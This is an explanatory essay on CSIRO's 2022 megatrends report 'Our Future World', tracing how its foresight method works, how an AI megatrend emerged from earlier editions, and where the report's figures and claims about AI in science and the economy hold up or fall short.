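# CSIRO's 2022 megatrends report "Our Future World" and what it says about AI

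## What is "Our Future World", and how were its seven megatrends chosen?

*Our Future World* is a report on long-term global change, published in July 2022 by CSIRO (the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation), Australia's national science agency. It describes seven "megatrends" that CSIRO expects to affect Australian companies, governments and communities over the 20 years to 2042. They include adaptation to a changing climate, the growth of the digital economy and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI). The report updates a 2012 report of the same name. All amounts of money are in Australian dollars.

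*Our Future World* (Naughtin, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2022) lists Claire Naughtin and Stefan Hajkowicz as joint first authors, with Hajkowicz as corresponding author, the contact for enquiries. The other five authors are Emma Schleiger, Alexandra Bratanova, Alicia Cameron, T. Zamin and A. Dutta. CSIRO's news release (2022) also calls Naughtin and Hajkowicz "co-lead" authors. Some accounts mistakenly name Hajkowicz as the sole lead author, possibly because he was already leading CSIRO Futures, the agency's foresight team, by 2013, according to the property group GPT (2013).

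### Trends, megatrends and the futures cone

Cardiff University's *Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures* describes a trend as something that began in the past, is happening now and has enough momentum that it will probably continue, such as the ageing of a population. Naughtin and colleagues define a megatrend as a course of change that will probably transform people's lives, organisations and whole societies. It usually takes years or decades to play out, and it forms where several narrower trends meet. For example, the report treats online shopping, remote work and medical consultations by video as parts of one megatrend, "Diving into digital". The word goes back to the American writer John Naisbitt, whose book *Megatrends* was a bestseller in 1982.

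*Our Future World* is based on strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to inform decisions. Traditional forecasting tries to predict just one. Hajkowicz and Naughtin (2022), in *Report identifies seven 'global megatrends' shaping the 21st century*, compare foresight to reading ocean currents. An experienced surfer can ride out past the breaking waves on a rip current that is dangerous to an unprepared swimmer.

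Foresight researchers often draw their subject as a futures cone. The tip is the present, and the cone widens with time because more and more things could happen. It contains nested classes of probable, plausible and possible futures, which get wider and less certain in that order. Preferable futures are a separate class based on what people want, which may be unlikely.

"Our Future World" uses megatrends to understand "probable changes". It gives each megatrend one main storyline and only occasionally mentions how things might go otherwise. So although the report describes foresight as the study of many futures, it comes closer to presenting a single future made up of seven megatrends.

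### From a horizon scan to seven megatrends

Naughtin and colleagues set out their method in two pages at the back of the report, as a general procedure of five steps.

1. The researchers define the scope and the questions that the study should answer, and read up on the background.
2. They carry out a horizon scan, a broad search for signs of change, and sort what they find into five kinds: geopolitical, economic, environmental, social and technological. They then screen, validate and rank the results to arrive at a set of trends.
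3. They group trends that share causes or effects. Each group is a candidate megatrend.
4. They write a narrative for each megatrend and communicate it.
5. Organisations use the narratives in their strategy, planning and decisions.

Steps two and three involve most of the work. The health megatrend is an example. Australia's population is ageing, which is a social trend. Spending on health care roughly doubled in real terms between 2001 and 2018, which is an economic trend. Faster DNA sequencing, a technological trend, helps scientists identify new virus variants. All three relate to how much health care people will need and what it can do for them, so the report groups them under "The escalating health imperative". The report has more than 70 entries on trends like these, most of them a paragraph long.

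"Our Future World" draws on academic papers, government and industry reports, organisations' databases, media articles, and interviews and focus groups with people inside and outside CSIRO. In the news release, Hajkowicz referred to "thousands of data points collected over decades". But the pages on method do not give the number of people interviewed, list the trends that the authors considered and dropped, or explain how they ranked the rest. Without these details, another team that followed the five steps could not tell whether it had repeated the study.

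The definition of a megatrend has a firmer basis. Naughtin, Schleiger, Bratanova and Hajkowicz reviewed 217 studies of megatrends published between 1982 and 2020, and found that close to half dated from the most recent decade. Their review was still unpublished when the report came out, so readers in 2022 could not check it. The journal *Futures* published it in 2024 as *Forty years in the making*. The review supports the report's use of the term, but it cannot show whether these seven megatrends are the right ones.

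The table gives the seven in the report's order, with one of the authors' figures for six of them.

| Megatrend | What it covers | One figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to a changing climate | Protecting livelihoods, infrastructure and quality of life as the climate changes | Natural disasters cost Australia $13.2 billion in 2017; the projection for 2050 is $39.3 billion a year |
| Leaner, cleaner and greener | The push to reach net-zero emissions, protect biodiversity and use resources efficiently | Renewables should supply 80% of the growth in global electricity demand to 2030 |
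| The escalating health imperative | Promoting health in the face of ageing, new diseases and unhealthy lifestyles | 20.5% of Australian adults reported high or very high psychological distress in November 2020, against 13% before COVID-19 |
| Geopolitical shifts | Efforts to secure global stability, trade and economic growth | Global military spending reached $2,886 billion in 2020, or 2.4% of world GDP |
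| Diving into digital | The growth of the digital and data economy | Over 40% of workers regularly worked remotely at the start of 2021; about 25% worked from home at least weekly before COVID-19 |
| Increasingly autonomous | The rise of AI and advanced autonomous systems to raise productivity and output in all industries | – |
| Unlocking the human dimension | The growing weight of diversity, equity and transparency in decisions | Trust in government in Australia fell from 61% in 2021 to 52% in 2022 |

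Some of these numbers are measurements and others are projections. "Our Future World" takes them from other organisations. The disaster costs come from the consultancy Deloitte, and the trust scores come from the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual opinion survey. The numbers show that a trend exists or that somebody expects it to continue, but they don't measure the megatrend as a whole.

CSIRO announced in its news release that trust in government had declined by 14.8%. This is a relative decline. Trust fell from 61% to 52%, a drop of nine percentage points, which is 14.8% of the original 61%. A reader could easily mistake the figure for a fall of almost 15 percentage points.

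### Can a megatrend turn out to be wrong?

"Our Future World" calls its seven megatrends probable, but it doesn't give a percentage or range for any of them or rank them by likelihood. Its wording is also inconsistent. In the diagram of its method, step three identifies "plausible futures", which occupy a wider ring of the cone than probable ones.

"Our Future World" also does not specify what would count against a megatrend. Many of its entries contain testable forecasts, such as the expectation that electric cars would match petrol cars on price by 2025. But if that forecast failed, "Leaner, cleaner and greener" would still stand, since it describes only a "global push" in a certain direction. The problem is clearer in "Diving into digital", which would stand whether Australians moved to the regions or to the big cities. One entry reports that capital cities lost 26,000 people in the year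 to April 2021 while regional Australia gained 70,900, and connects the shift to remote work. A neighbouring entry, "The ongoing pull of big city life", cites long-range forecasts of growth in Melbourne, Brisbane and Sydney. The report acknowledges that the two run somewhat counter to each other.

The grouping of trends into megatrends was also a matter of judgement. Cybercrime appears under "Geopolitical shifts" but would fit just as well under "Diving into digital", which includes urbanisation. House prices and global poverty are both in "Unlocking the human dimension". Each placement is defensible, but another team could have grouped the trends differently and ended up with five megatrends or nine. *What are megatrends?*, from Sydney Business Insights at the University of Sydney, lists six, including "accelerating individualisation", which has no direct counterpart in CSIRO's set. Artuso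 and Guijt (2020), in *Will the real megatrend please stand up?*, compared 22 scans of megatrends for the charity Oxfam and sorted the contents into four clusters.

This doesn't make the underlying trends doubtful. Technology appears in all of these lists, which is mildly reassuring, but the agreement may partly reflect shared reading. Authors in this field draw heavily on one another's work. Cardiff University, for example, built its overview from ten earlier trend documents.

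Some people who work in foresight object to megatrends more fundamentally. *Beyond megatrends* argues that they tell us more about the spirit of the time than about possible futures, and suggests considering them alongside "wild cards", surprising events that would upset the expected course. Futures Garden, a website on ideas of the future, notes that popular megatrends such as globalisation, climate change and digitalisation are also standard examples of "future imaginaries", the pictures of the future that a society shares. *Keynote megatrends vs foresight*, a 2022 talk at a Danish IT conference, recommended scepticism about megatrends and proposed foresight as the alternative. That contrast fits a little awkwardly with CSIRO's report, which presents megatrends as a product of foresight. Foresight has also been criticised, and *Theory of and within foresight* cites researchers who say the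 field lacks a coherent theoretical basis.

The usual reply is that the aim was preparation rather than prediction. Spitz (2024), in *Why shifting from prediction to foresight can help us plan*, says that foresight may predict possible futures but is more useful in helping people prepare for them. Naughtin made a similar case in CSIRO's news release, saying that an organisation can test its strategy against the megatrends, as engineers test a new aircraft in a wind tunnel, to see whether the strategy is robust "whatever the future holds".

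The argument that foresight is meant to improve decisions rather than predict the future is a fair reply to anyone who wants dates and percentages, but it suits scenarios better than megatrends. Scenarios let planners test a strategy against several futures. The seven megatrends have one storyline each and together describe a single future, so a strategy that copes with it might still fail in another. CSIRO's release also describes the report as "predicting" the likely impact of global forces on Australia, so CSIRO did not keep to the distinction itself. If the goal is better decisions, the report's success should be judged by the decisions people made with it.

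### Who has used the megatrends, and to what effect

Naughtin and colleagues name three organisations that have used CSIRO's megatrends. The Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, drew on them when it restructured its institutional banking business. Intract, an Indigenous-owned construction firm in Darwin, used them in decisions about new industrial technology. Naughtin and colleagues give figures only for GPT, a property group unrelated to the language models of that name. They say GPT used megatrends to inform $1.2 billion of new investment in logistics and warehousing from 2012 to 2015, and that this led to a 12.7% increase in net operating income.

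CSIRO's megatrends research seems to have influenced GPT, which worked with CSIRO Futures on a study of six megatrends for the property sector. One of them, "Behind the Scenes", was that online shopping and world trade would raise demand for warehouses. GPT's sustainability manager, Bruce Precious, said in a speech that the company's immediate response was to sell some of its retail property and invest more in logistics, according to The Fifth Estate (2013), a news site on sustainable building. GPT's own summary lists the move out of retail as progress already made, but does not specify whether it began before the study or because of it.

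The 12.7% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT's *2014 Annual Result Datapack* shows that net operating income from logistics did rise by 12.7%, from $76.2 million in 2013 to $85.9 million in 2014. But that is one division in one year, and the sentence in CSIRO's report reads as if it described the whole company. GPT's funds from operations, its main measure of underlying earnings, rose by 1.0%. Comparable income from logistics, which is meant to exclude the effect of purchases and sales, fell by 0.5%. So the division earned more mainly because it owned more warehouses, which would have brought in more rent whether or not a megatrends study had influenced the decision to buy them.

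A better test is whether the money earned more in logistics than it would have elsewhere, and the results here are more favourable to CSIRO. Logistics property returned 12.7% in 2014 (the same number by coincidence), counting both income and changes in value, compared with 9.0% for retail and 8.6% for offices. But that is only one year, and GPT (2015) gave other reasons for the return: investors' strong demand for yield and the expansion of the company's own development business. It also described the logistics market as highly competitive, which suggests that many investors had reached the same view independently of CSIRO. The case shows that a large company took the megatrends seriously enough to act on them, but not how much of the return was due to them.

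All three examples also predate the 2022 report, so they concern CSIRO's earlier megatrends. For the current seven, the visible evidence is that government bodies are circulating them. The Australian Public Service Academy hosts a copy of *Our Future World* for government staff, and Victoria's emergency-management inspectorate, IGEM, presents the seven megatrends on its website. CSIRO offers strategy workshops based on the report as part of its consultancy work, so it has an interest in its own success stories.

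CSIRO's foresight work has since moved some way towards what the critics asked for. In September 2026 the mental health organisation Beyond Blue launched CSIRO's *The Future We Choose* (2026), a study of mental health in Australia over the next decade, which it had commissioned "using CSIRO's strategic foresight methodology". Like the 2022 report, the study starts from social, technological, economic, environmental and geopolitical forces. Rather than megatrends, it presents four possible scenarios, which let Beyond Blue plan for more than one future. It also describes five shifts that would move the system from responding to crises towards preventing them, such as earlier support and stronger community connection.

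## How did AI come to have a megatrend of its own?

"Increasingly autonomous" has the shortest history of the seven megatrends. The two earlier editions of *Our Future World*, a draft in 2010 and a full report in 2012, had no megatrend about AI. AI first appeared in CSIRO's lists in 2015, as one item among several. By 2022 it had become the main subject of a megatrend that was originally about innovation in general.

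### Five megatrends and eight megashocks

CSIRO began its foresight work in 2009 to help plan its own research, and the results reached the public partly by accident. At a conference in Melbourne in early 2010, the video link to an overseas consulting firm failed. The journalist Kerry O'Brien, who was facilitating, asked if there was a Plan B, and a CSIRO team presented its unfinished work on megatrends instead.

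Stefan Hajkowicz and James Moody wrote the draft, which came out that March. Forty colleagues nominated about 100 trends, and the two authors reduced these to 19 and then to five megatrends, according to *CSIRO Goes in for Prognostication* (2010). TABLE (2010), a website on food systems, summarised the five:

- "More from less": rising demand for shrinking natural resources.
- "A personal touch": services tailored to individual customers.
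- "Divergent demographics": ageing and unhealthy lifestyles in rich countries, high birth rates and hunger in poor ones.
- "On the move": people changing jobs, moving house and travelling more often.
- "i World": a digital counterpart for everything in the natural world.

Only "i World" was about computing. It covered growth in computing power, memory and the number of devices on the internet. Neither TABLE's summary nor CSIRO's news release, *Megatrends and megashocks* (2010), mentions AI, robots or automation.

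The draft also listed eight "megashocks", sudden events that are very hard to predict and have far-reaching effects. Hajkowicz and Moody chose them from 36 global risks that the World Economic Forum had identified in 2009. The eight were a collapse in asset prices, a slowing Chinese economy, spikes in oil and gas prices, extreme weather linked to climate change, a pandemic, biodiversity loss, terrorism and the risks of nanotechnology. None was about computing or automation. The 2012 edition defined megashocks but did not list any, and the 2022 edition left them out, although by then a pandemic had reshaped several of its chapters.

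### The 2012 report had no AI in it

CSIRO's 2012 edition, by Hajkowicz, Hannah Cook and Anna Littleboy, had six megatrends. The digital one, "Virtually here", was mostly about shopping and working online. Online shopping made up about 6% of Australian retail sales, and the authors expected it to keep growing quickly. The government wanted at least 12% of employees to have teleworking arrangements by 2020. "Virtually here" also covered house-sharing and car-sharing services, freelancing websites, parcel delivery, offices without assigned desks, and cybercrime, which cost Australia over $1 billion a year.

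The words "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "robot" and "automation" do not appear in the report. The nearest passage is one sentence in "Great expectations", the megatrend about consumers, which mentions software that recommends new music based on what a person already has.

The report discusses what technology might do to jobs, but it considers only competition from other people, not the possibility that software might do the work itself. An entry on offshoring cites an estimate that companies moved US$81.4 billion of work abroad in 2005. The report predicts that this competition will grow as workers in developing countries become more skilled and technology lets more jobs be done remotely.

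Another entry describes how Kodak built one of the first digital cameras in 1975 but, by most accounts, acted too slowly on what it knew. Nobody knew how large online retail and telework would become, but the authors used Kodak to warn that it would be "too late to respond if and when the answer is obvious", and that warning applies at least as well to AI.

AI was already fairly well known in 2012. *Digital Megatrends*, a CSIRO report (Hajkowicz and Dawson, 2019), includes a timeline of nine AI breakthroughs, three of them from 2012 or earlier. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Google's automated car passed a driving test in Nevada in 2012.

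### Where "The innovation imperative" came from

A table in the 2022 report, headed "From 2012… To now and beyond…", pairs each of the seven megatrends with a predecessor. It pairs "Increasingly autonomous" with "The innovation imperative", but the 2012 report contains no such megatrend.

*Global Megatrends* (Hajkowicz, 2015) kept the six megatrends of 2012 and added a seventh, "The innovation imperative". These seven are the predecessors listed in the 2022 table, so the column presented as starting from 2012 actually starts from 2015. This makes no difference for six of the megatrends, but it gives the false impression that CSIRO's 2012 report already included a predecessor to the AI megatrend.

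Hajkowicz set out the argument for the new megatrend in *The seventh megatrend*, a May 2015 post on CSIRO's blog. He wrote that Australian productivity had peaked in about 2004 and then declined. The country had already made the easy gains, such as mining high-grade ore and opening up new land, so further growth would have to come from new ideas. Hajkowicz listed AI among the topics that had emerged since 2012, and included AI and autonomous systems in a list of promising research fields with regenerative medicine, energy storage and informatics. The megatrend covered innovation as a whole, and AI was one example of the innovation Australia needed.

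"The innovation imperative" was also an odd megatrend, because it was largely advice on how to respond to the changes that the other six described. In a recording that CSIRO (2015) published to accompany the book, Hajkowicz said that the other megatrends "all point towards" it.

CSIRO seems to have been unsure where "The innovation imperative" belonged. Hajkowicz (2015), in *Riding the waves of innovation and globalisation for the next 20 years*, a set of slides from the same month as the book *Global Megatrends*, presented a revised list of seven megatrends and added this one after them as an extra. CSIRO's strategy of July 2015, *Australia's innovation catalyst*, did the same. The strategy placed AI under a different megatrend, "Digital immersion", in a list with computing power, data volumes and internet users. Slides by Hajkowicz from about 2016, also titled *Global Megatrends*, used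 the same arrangement. Their part on innovation covered productivity and shorter working weeks, while "Digital immersion" included a robot that could fold a towel in 20 minutes after seven years of work by scientists in Berkeley.

AI had a CSIRO megatrend to itself by June 2019. *Digital Megatrends*, a report by Hajkowicz and Dawson that covered only digital technology, opened with "Smarter machines", a megatrend about the growing abilities and use of AI. They reported that 14 advanced economies had recently announced AI programmes totalling $86 billion, and attributed the excitement to the prospect of machines that learn and solve problems "without explicit guidance from a human". Three years later, "Increasingly autonomous" opened by describing machines that solve problems "without explicit human guidance".

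So "Increasingly autonomous" replaced "The innovation imperative" in the list, but it took much of its subject matter from "Smarter machines", which the 2022 table does not mention. This would explain why three of the ten entries in the AI chapter are about research and development spending in general: how much the world spends, how the spending is shifting towards Asia, and how Australia's spending has fallen as a share of GDP. They mention AI only once, in the last sentence of the entry on Australia. Naughtin and colleagues say they included these entries because investment in research drives progress in AI. But it also drives progress in vaccines and batteries, and the three entries would fit a chapter on innovation better than one on autonomous machines.

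### What happened to the other six

The other megatrends have clearer predecessors, all of which really are in the 2012 report.

| 2012 | 2022 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Going, going… gone? | Adapting to a changing climate | From a chance to limit the damage to living with extreme weather; biodiversity moved to "Leaner, cleaner and greener" |
| More from less | Leaner, cleaner and greener | From scarce resources to possible solutions, such as alternative proteins, advanced recycling and net-zero energy |
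| Forever young | The escalating health imperative | From ageing and retirement to pandemics, drug-resistant infections and mental health |
| The silk highway | Geopolitical shifts | From Asian growth as an opportunity to disrupted trade, tension and defence spending |
| Virtually here | Diving into digital | From forecasts of online shopping and telework to their rapid spread during the pandemic |
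| Great expectations | Unlocking the human dimension | From personalised services and experiences to trust, transparency and fairness |

The most striking change is in "The silk highway". The 2012 report said that Australian exports to China had jumped 35% in a year, to $70.5 billion, and described Australia as stepping into "the Asian Century". The main risk it described from China was that the Chinese economy would slow down and buy less Australian coal and iron ore. The 2022 report described Chinese tariffs and sanctions on Australian coal, beef, wine and barley. It still forecast strong growth in Asia, but the megatrend was now about security. The 2012 report was fairly accurate about the direction of economic change, but not about what it would mean for Australia.

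The table also makes the history look tidier than it was. The 2015 strategy included a megatrend called "Porous boundaries", about looser and more networked organisations. It does not appear in the 2022 table, which skips the 2015 list. "On the move", from the 2010 draft, was gone by 2012. Megatrends are supposed to play out over years or decades, so it is a little awkward that some lasted only one or two editions. The underlying changes may well have continued after CSIRO stopped listing them, but in that case the headings depend heavily on what CSIRO finds interesting at the time.

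### From "plausible" to "probable"

Between 2012 and 2022 CSIRO also became more confident about the status of its megatrends, at least in its choice of words. The 2012 report aimed for the "plausible" class of the futures cone, which it described as a balance of evidence and imagination. Probable futures, by contrast, were those that researchers could forecast from historical data by statistical inference, such as population growth. According to the report, many important trends had too few such data, and a report limited to probable futures would not be very insightful. Hajkowicz and Dawson were still writing about "plausible futures" in 2019.

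Naughtin and colleagues did not explain their switch to "probable" in 2022, or define the word.

The 2022 report drew on more evidence than the 2012 report, citing over 350 references compared with about 100. Some of the forecasts were better too. The 2012 report used a United Nations estimate that food production would have to rise by 70% by 2050, while the 2022 report cites a later analysis that puts the growth in demand at 35–56%. Some earlier megatrends had also proved right about the direction of change. For example, online shopping grew from about 6% of Australian retail sales to 16.3% in 2020–21, partly because of the pandemic.

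Naughtin and colleagues collected other organisations' figures and grouped them by judgement, as CSIRO had done in 2012. They did not do the statistical work that their predecessors had thought impossible. They also did not count how many of the 2012 forecasts had come true, though a good record would be a fair reason to speak of probable changes even without a statistical model. Individual forecasts, such as those for the ageing of the population, do meet the 2012 standard for "probable", but some forecasts already met it in 2012.

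AI does not meet it. In its chapter "Increasingly autonomous", "Our Future World" mentions three scenarios for the 2020s: growth continues, it levels off, or AI enters another "winter", a period of falling investment and interest. The report does not assign a probability to any of them. Elsewhere the chapter calls continued growth in AI research "likely", which may have been a good judgement but was not based on a statistical forecast. "Plausible" would have been a more accurate description of the megatrend as a whole.

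### Why the method was late to AI

CSIRO's 2012 report aimed to base every megatrend on evidence that it was already happening. Its team drew on a database to which CSIRO staff could add trends, interviewed the agency's directors and scientists, and sorted the results at a two-day workshop in Brisbane. Requiring such evidence keeps out wild speculation, but it also favours changes that many people have already noticed. *Present Megatrends* (2010), a blog post by a visitor at CSIRO's computing research centre, had similarly described the 2010 draft as a useful summary that contained nothing really new, and said its authors admitted this.

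That doesn't fully explain the absence of AI, because evidence such as Watson's televised victory was available. Perhaps nobody added AI to the database, or perhaps somebody did and the workshop passed over it. The 2012 report doesn't record which trends were rejected, so we can't tell. Its methods section defines two tools that might have helped, "weak signals" (scraps of little-known information that could point to major change) and "disruptive technologies", but the report has no separate list of either. A short list of technologies to watch could have included AI without a prediction of how far it would go.

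Naughtin and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by saying that megatrends need regular updating. They wrote that their list included some trends that "were not on the horizon 10 years ago". They did not specify which, and AI fits better into another of their categories, early trends that had sped up dramatically. The 2012 report had also promised frequent updates, although its authors expected the content of the megatrends to "stabilise".

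The updates did add AI. Hajkowicz named it as a new topic within three years of the 2012 report, and it had its own megatrend in a specialist report by 2019. But the next edition of *Our Future World* came ten years after the 2012 one, too late to help with decisions people had already made. The 2012 edition was meant to inform planning up to 2032. A company that used it to choose a 20-year investment would have been halfway through that investment by the time the flagship report had a chapter on AI.

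## What does "Increasingly autonomous" say about AI in the economy and in science?

CSIRO's chapter on AI opens with a large claim: practically all industries and areas of policy, in every region of the world, are increasingly adopting the technology. Ten short entries follow, one for each trend:

- AI research and capability: the growth in AI publications, new abilities such as generating text and images, better computing hardware, and AI's history of "summers and winters".
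- Applications: a growing range of practical uses.
- Science: AI as a route to new discoveries.
- Research spending: the three entries on the world, Asia and Australia.
- The ethics of AI.

None of the ten gives the share of businesses that use AI. The evidence for the opening claim is mainly publication counts, a market forecast and four Australian examples.

### Counting papers

The number of peer-reviewed AI publications grew nearly 12-fold between 2000 and 2019, and AI's share of all publications rose from 0.8% to 3.8%. China produced 22.4% of the AI papers in 2019, ahead of the European Union (16.4%) and the United States (14.6%). CSIRO took these figures from the 2021 edition of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University.

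Part of the 12-fold rise in AI papers comes from growth in scientific publishing overall. AI's share of papers grew 4.75 times (3.8 ÷ 0.8), so the number of papers on all subjects must have grown about 2.5 times (12 ÷ 4.75). AI papers would have increased by that much even if scientists had been no more interested in AI in 2019 than in 2000. The share is therefore the better measure of growing interest, and a 4.75-fold rise is still large.

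CSIRO soon published its own count in *Artificial intelligence for science* (Hajkowicz, Naughtin and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched The Lens, a database of scholarly publications, for peer-reviewed work with any of 214 AI phrases in the title, abstract or keywords. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had drawn up the phrases with experts. By September 2022 the search matched 5.7% of that year's publications, up from 1.2% in 2000. That is also a 4.75-fold rise, but over 22 years instead of 19, so growth looks a little slower on this count. The share in 2022 ranged from 29.5% in computer science to 3.5% in medicine and 1.4% in veterinary science.

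In a later journal article, *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (2023), Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues screened 137 million publications from 1960 to 2021, found 3.1 million about AI, and sorted them into 333 fields. The share of fields with AI papers was 14% in 1960, passed 50% by 1972 and 80% by 1986, and now exceeds 98%.

A field counts as soon as it has any AI papers, so the 1986 figure doesn't show how common AI was within each field. The same article has a more informative measure, the Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if AI papers were spread evenly across fields and 1 if they were all in one field. It fell from 0.91 in 1960 to 0.72 in 1980 and has changed little since. Nearly every field now has AI papers, but most of them still come from a few fields, especially computer science.

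Growth has continued since. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in science, reports that papers mentioning AI in the *Nature* family of journals rose more than seventy-fold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. As in the sum above, the total number of papers in those journals matters. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that AI adoption had recently grown exponentially in every field except mathematics and, to a lesser extent, energy.

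Even a careful count of papers is a weak measure of AI adoption, because a published system may never be used. Hajkowicz and colleagues cite a review of 62 studies that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course, none of which had produced a model fit for clinical use. A paper count would still include all 62 as AI adoption in medicine. It can also understate adoption, because scientists who use AI routinely may stop mentioning it in their abstracts.

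CSIRO cites a forecast by the International Data Corporation, a market research firm, that the global AI market would grow from $455 billion in 2021 to $665 billion in 2024. The size of the market depends on which products count as AI, and spending on a product doesn't show that it worked. CSIRO used the forecast partly because there was little data specifically on AI research spending.

### Before ChatGPT

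*Our Future World* came out four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the AI chapter, CSIRO wrote that generative models could already produce text, audio and images indistinguishable from the real thing. The chapter does not name large language models, the generative models behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in response to a request.

The main use CSIRO described for generative models was making synthetic data. A hospital's patient records, for example, may be too private to share, so researchers can generate artificial records with similar patterns and train other AI systems on those. The entry also mentions deepfakes, but it does not predict that office workers, students and programmers would soon be using generative models directly, all day, for ordinary tasks.

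The entry on hardware covers two developments. The first, already under way, was the design of processors for matrix algebra, the arithmetic that makes up most of the work in machine learning. The second was quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers can. Private funding for quantum companies had risen from $130 million in 2015 and 2016 combined to $595 million in the following two years. CSIRO described a possible scenario in which quantum computing would transform AI, but rightly cautioned that there were "many unknowns". The discussion of processors has been the better guide, because the big gains since 2022 have come from language models running on conventional chips.

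### Sharks, bushfires and flight plans

CSIRO gives four examples of useful AI, all Australian:

- Spark, which simulates how a bushfire will spread so that firefighters can plan.
- Constellation, which plans flights for the airline Qantas to save time and fuel.
- A system from the Canberra company Seeing Machines that watches truck drivers through a camera and alerts them when they are tired.
- Drones from the Brisbane company Ripper Corp that look for sharks near beaches.

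These are sensible examples of AI doing narrow jobs, but the praise for them mostly comes from the people who built them. CSIRO developed Spark. CSIRO's description of Constellation as the world's most advanced flight-planning system is based on a web page of the University of Sydney, whose robotics centre developed it. The only performance figures are for the drones, 93% accuracy against 16% for a human observer, and they come from Ripper Corp's own website.

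The shark figures may be right, but they are hard to interpret. The chapter does not say whether the observers were watching drone footage or standing on the beach, which would make a great difference. It also does not say how often the drones raised false alarms, which matters because a system could miss very few sharks simply by flagging every dark patch.

### Will AI "augment, not replace" scientists?

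CSIRO makes its strongest claims about science, saying AI is transforming the "speed, quality and breadth" of practically every field. Its main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into. Scientists had spent decades trying to do this. Knowing the shape helps them work out what the protein does and design drugs that act on it. AlphaFold uses deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns patterns from known examples. According to Hajkowicz and colleagues, it has predicted structures for 98.5% of human proteins.

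CSIRO chose a good example, since Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind went on to share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, as the essay *Editor's view* recounts.

"Breadth" is more doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a study of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, found that scientists who use AI gain influence, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

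CSIRO's own researchers also became more careful about productivity. In 2022, Hajkowicz and colleagues collected impressive cases, such as a CSIRO robot that tests 12,000 solar cells in 24 hours, where people had managed 20 a day. They concluded that such cases did not prove a general gain, and the 2023 article describes the gain in science as "not yet well demonstrated".

CSIRO describes the Nobel Turing Challenge as the next frontier. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) proposed building "AI Scientists" that could do research autonomously and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. Such a system would have to choose its own topics, make discoveries at scale with little human help, and explain in publications why its results mattered.

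Kitano proposes that a machine generate and test as many hypotheses as it can, whereas most scientists pick the most promising question. His reason is that a result that looks dull may turn out to be a necessary step towards an important one. Two robots, Adam and Eve, had already run parts of this cycle, in yeast genetics and drug screening. Kitano calls them automated and not autonomous, because people had specified the problem and the procedure for them in detail.

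After describing the challenge, CSIRO predicts without qualification, citing Kitano, that AI "will augment, not replace, human scientists". Kitano does foresee a hybrid science of people and machines, but the challenge's stated aim is a system that outperforms the best human scientists, and it isn't obvious why nobody would use such a system in place of a person. Four months later, Hajkowicz and colleagues at CSIRO gave a reason. They thought AI was unlikely to do research by itself, because research takes creativity, judgement, logic and communication skills beyond current and foreseeable AI.

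The prediction, which came with no date or conditions, was too firm for a report covering the years to 2042. What AI researchers could foresee in 2022 was a poor basis for ruling out what machines would do over 20 years. AlphaFold had just solved a problem that scientists had worked on for decades, which should have made CSIRO more cautious about setting fixed limits.

How well CSIRO's sentence holds up also depends on what "augment" means. AI augmented people in the sense that they chose the protein problem, built AlphaFold and received the Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold made the predictions, and *Editor's view* treats it as a case in which AI, rather than human scientists, began to uncover truths about nature. AI can replace people in one part of research while augmenting them in the rest, which CSIRO's sentence doesn't allow for.

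The balance will probably differ between fields. Kitano expected progress in biology to depend on how quickly and accurately a laboratory could run experiments, and cell cultures take just as long to grow when a machine proposes the hypothesis. Mathematicians don't have to wait for such experiments. Hajkowicz and colleagues describe how, by 2022, machine learning had already found surprising patterns in the structure of knots, which researchers used to develop new conjectures.

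### The winter that did not come

CSIRO's chapter mistakenly dates AI's two past winters to the early 1960s and the early 1980s. Standard histories date the first from 1974 to about 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993, and Hajkowicz and colleagues used those dates themselves four months later. By their account, the 1960s were AI's first boom, and the early 1980s were part of the second, when Japan, Britain and the United States all put large sums into the field.

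The correct dates matter because they show what ended each boom. The first ended after the mathematician James Lighthill told the British Government that AI had failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives", and funders largely agreed. The second ended when companies decided that their investments were not paying off, and by 1993 more than 300 AI firms had closed or gone bankrupt.

CSIRO took its three scenarios for AI in the 2020s (growth, levelling off or another winter) from Yasnitsky's 2020 paper, *Whether Be New "Winter" of Artificial Intelligence?*. It left out the paper's conclusion that a decline in AI's popularity in the near future was "inevitable".

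Growth continued, as Hajkowicz and colleagues had predicted in 2023. They wrote that the next AI winter was not imminent and "may not come at all", and Hajkowicz made the same argument to the science magazine Cosmos.

One of their main arguments was weak, though. They pointed out that the current surge in AI papers was larger and broader than any before it, but their 2022 study had found no convincing sign of either earlier AI winter in the total number of AI papers, which kept growing through both. The only clear sign was during the first winter, when AI's share of computer science papers dropped and then stayed flat. A third winter could therefore have begun without showing up in the paper counts.

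Their other arguments were better. Computing had become cheap and data plentiful, and billions of people already used products with AI in them. The earlier AI winters came when the people paying for the technology lost patience with it, which is less likely when AI is part of a product they sell.

### The lag, and Australia's research budget

In every scenario, CSIRO expected a lag before businesses and governments could use recent breakthroughs. It did not say how long, so almost any delay would fit its prediction. Hajkowicz and colleagues point to a precedent in Solow's paradox, in which information technology coincides with modest or even negative productivity growth because organisations struggle to adapt to it. They thought AI could well follow the same pattern.

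Australian businesses spent $276.3 million on AI research and development (R&D) in 2021–22 and $668.3 million in 2023–24, according to Insurance Business' *AI push drives $24.4bn surge in Australian R&D spending*, which cites official statistics. These figures give only a partial view of AI in the economy because they measure its development more than its use. For example, they exclude a law firm's payments for a chatbot. The 142% rise also started from a small base, and even in 2023–24 AI accounted for less than 3% of the $24.4 billion that businesses spent on R&D.

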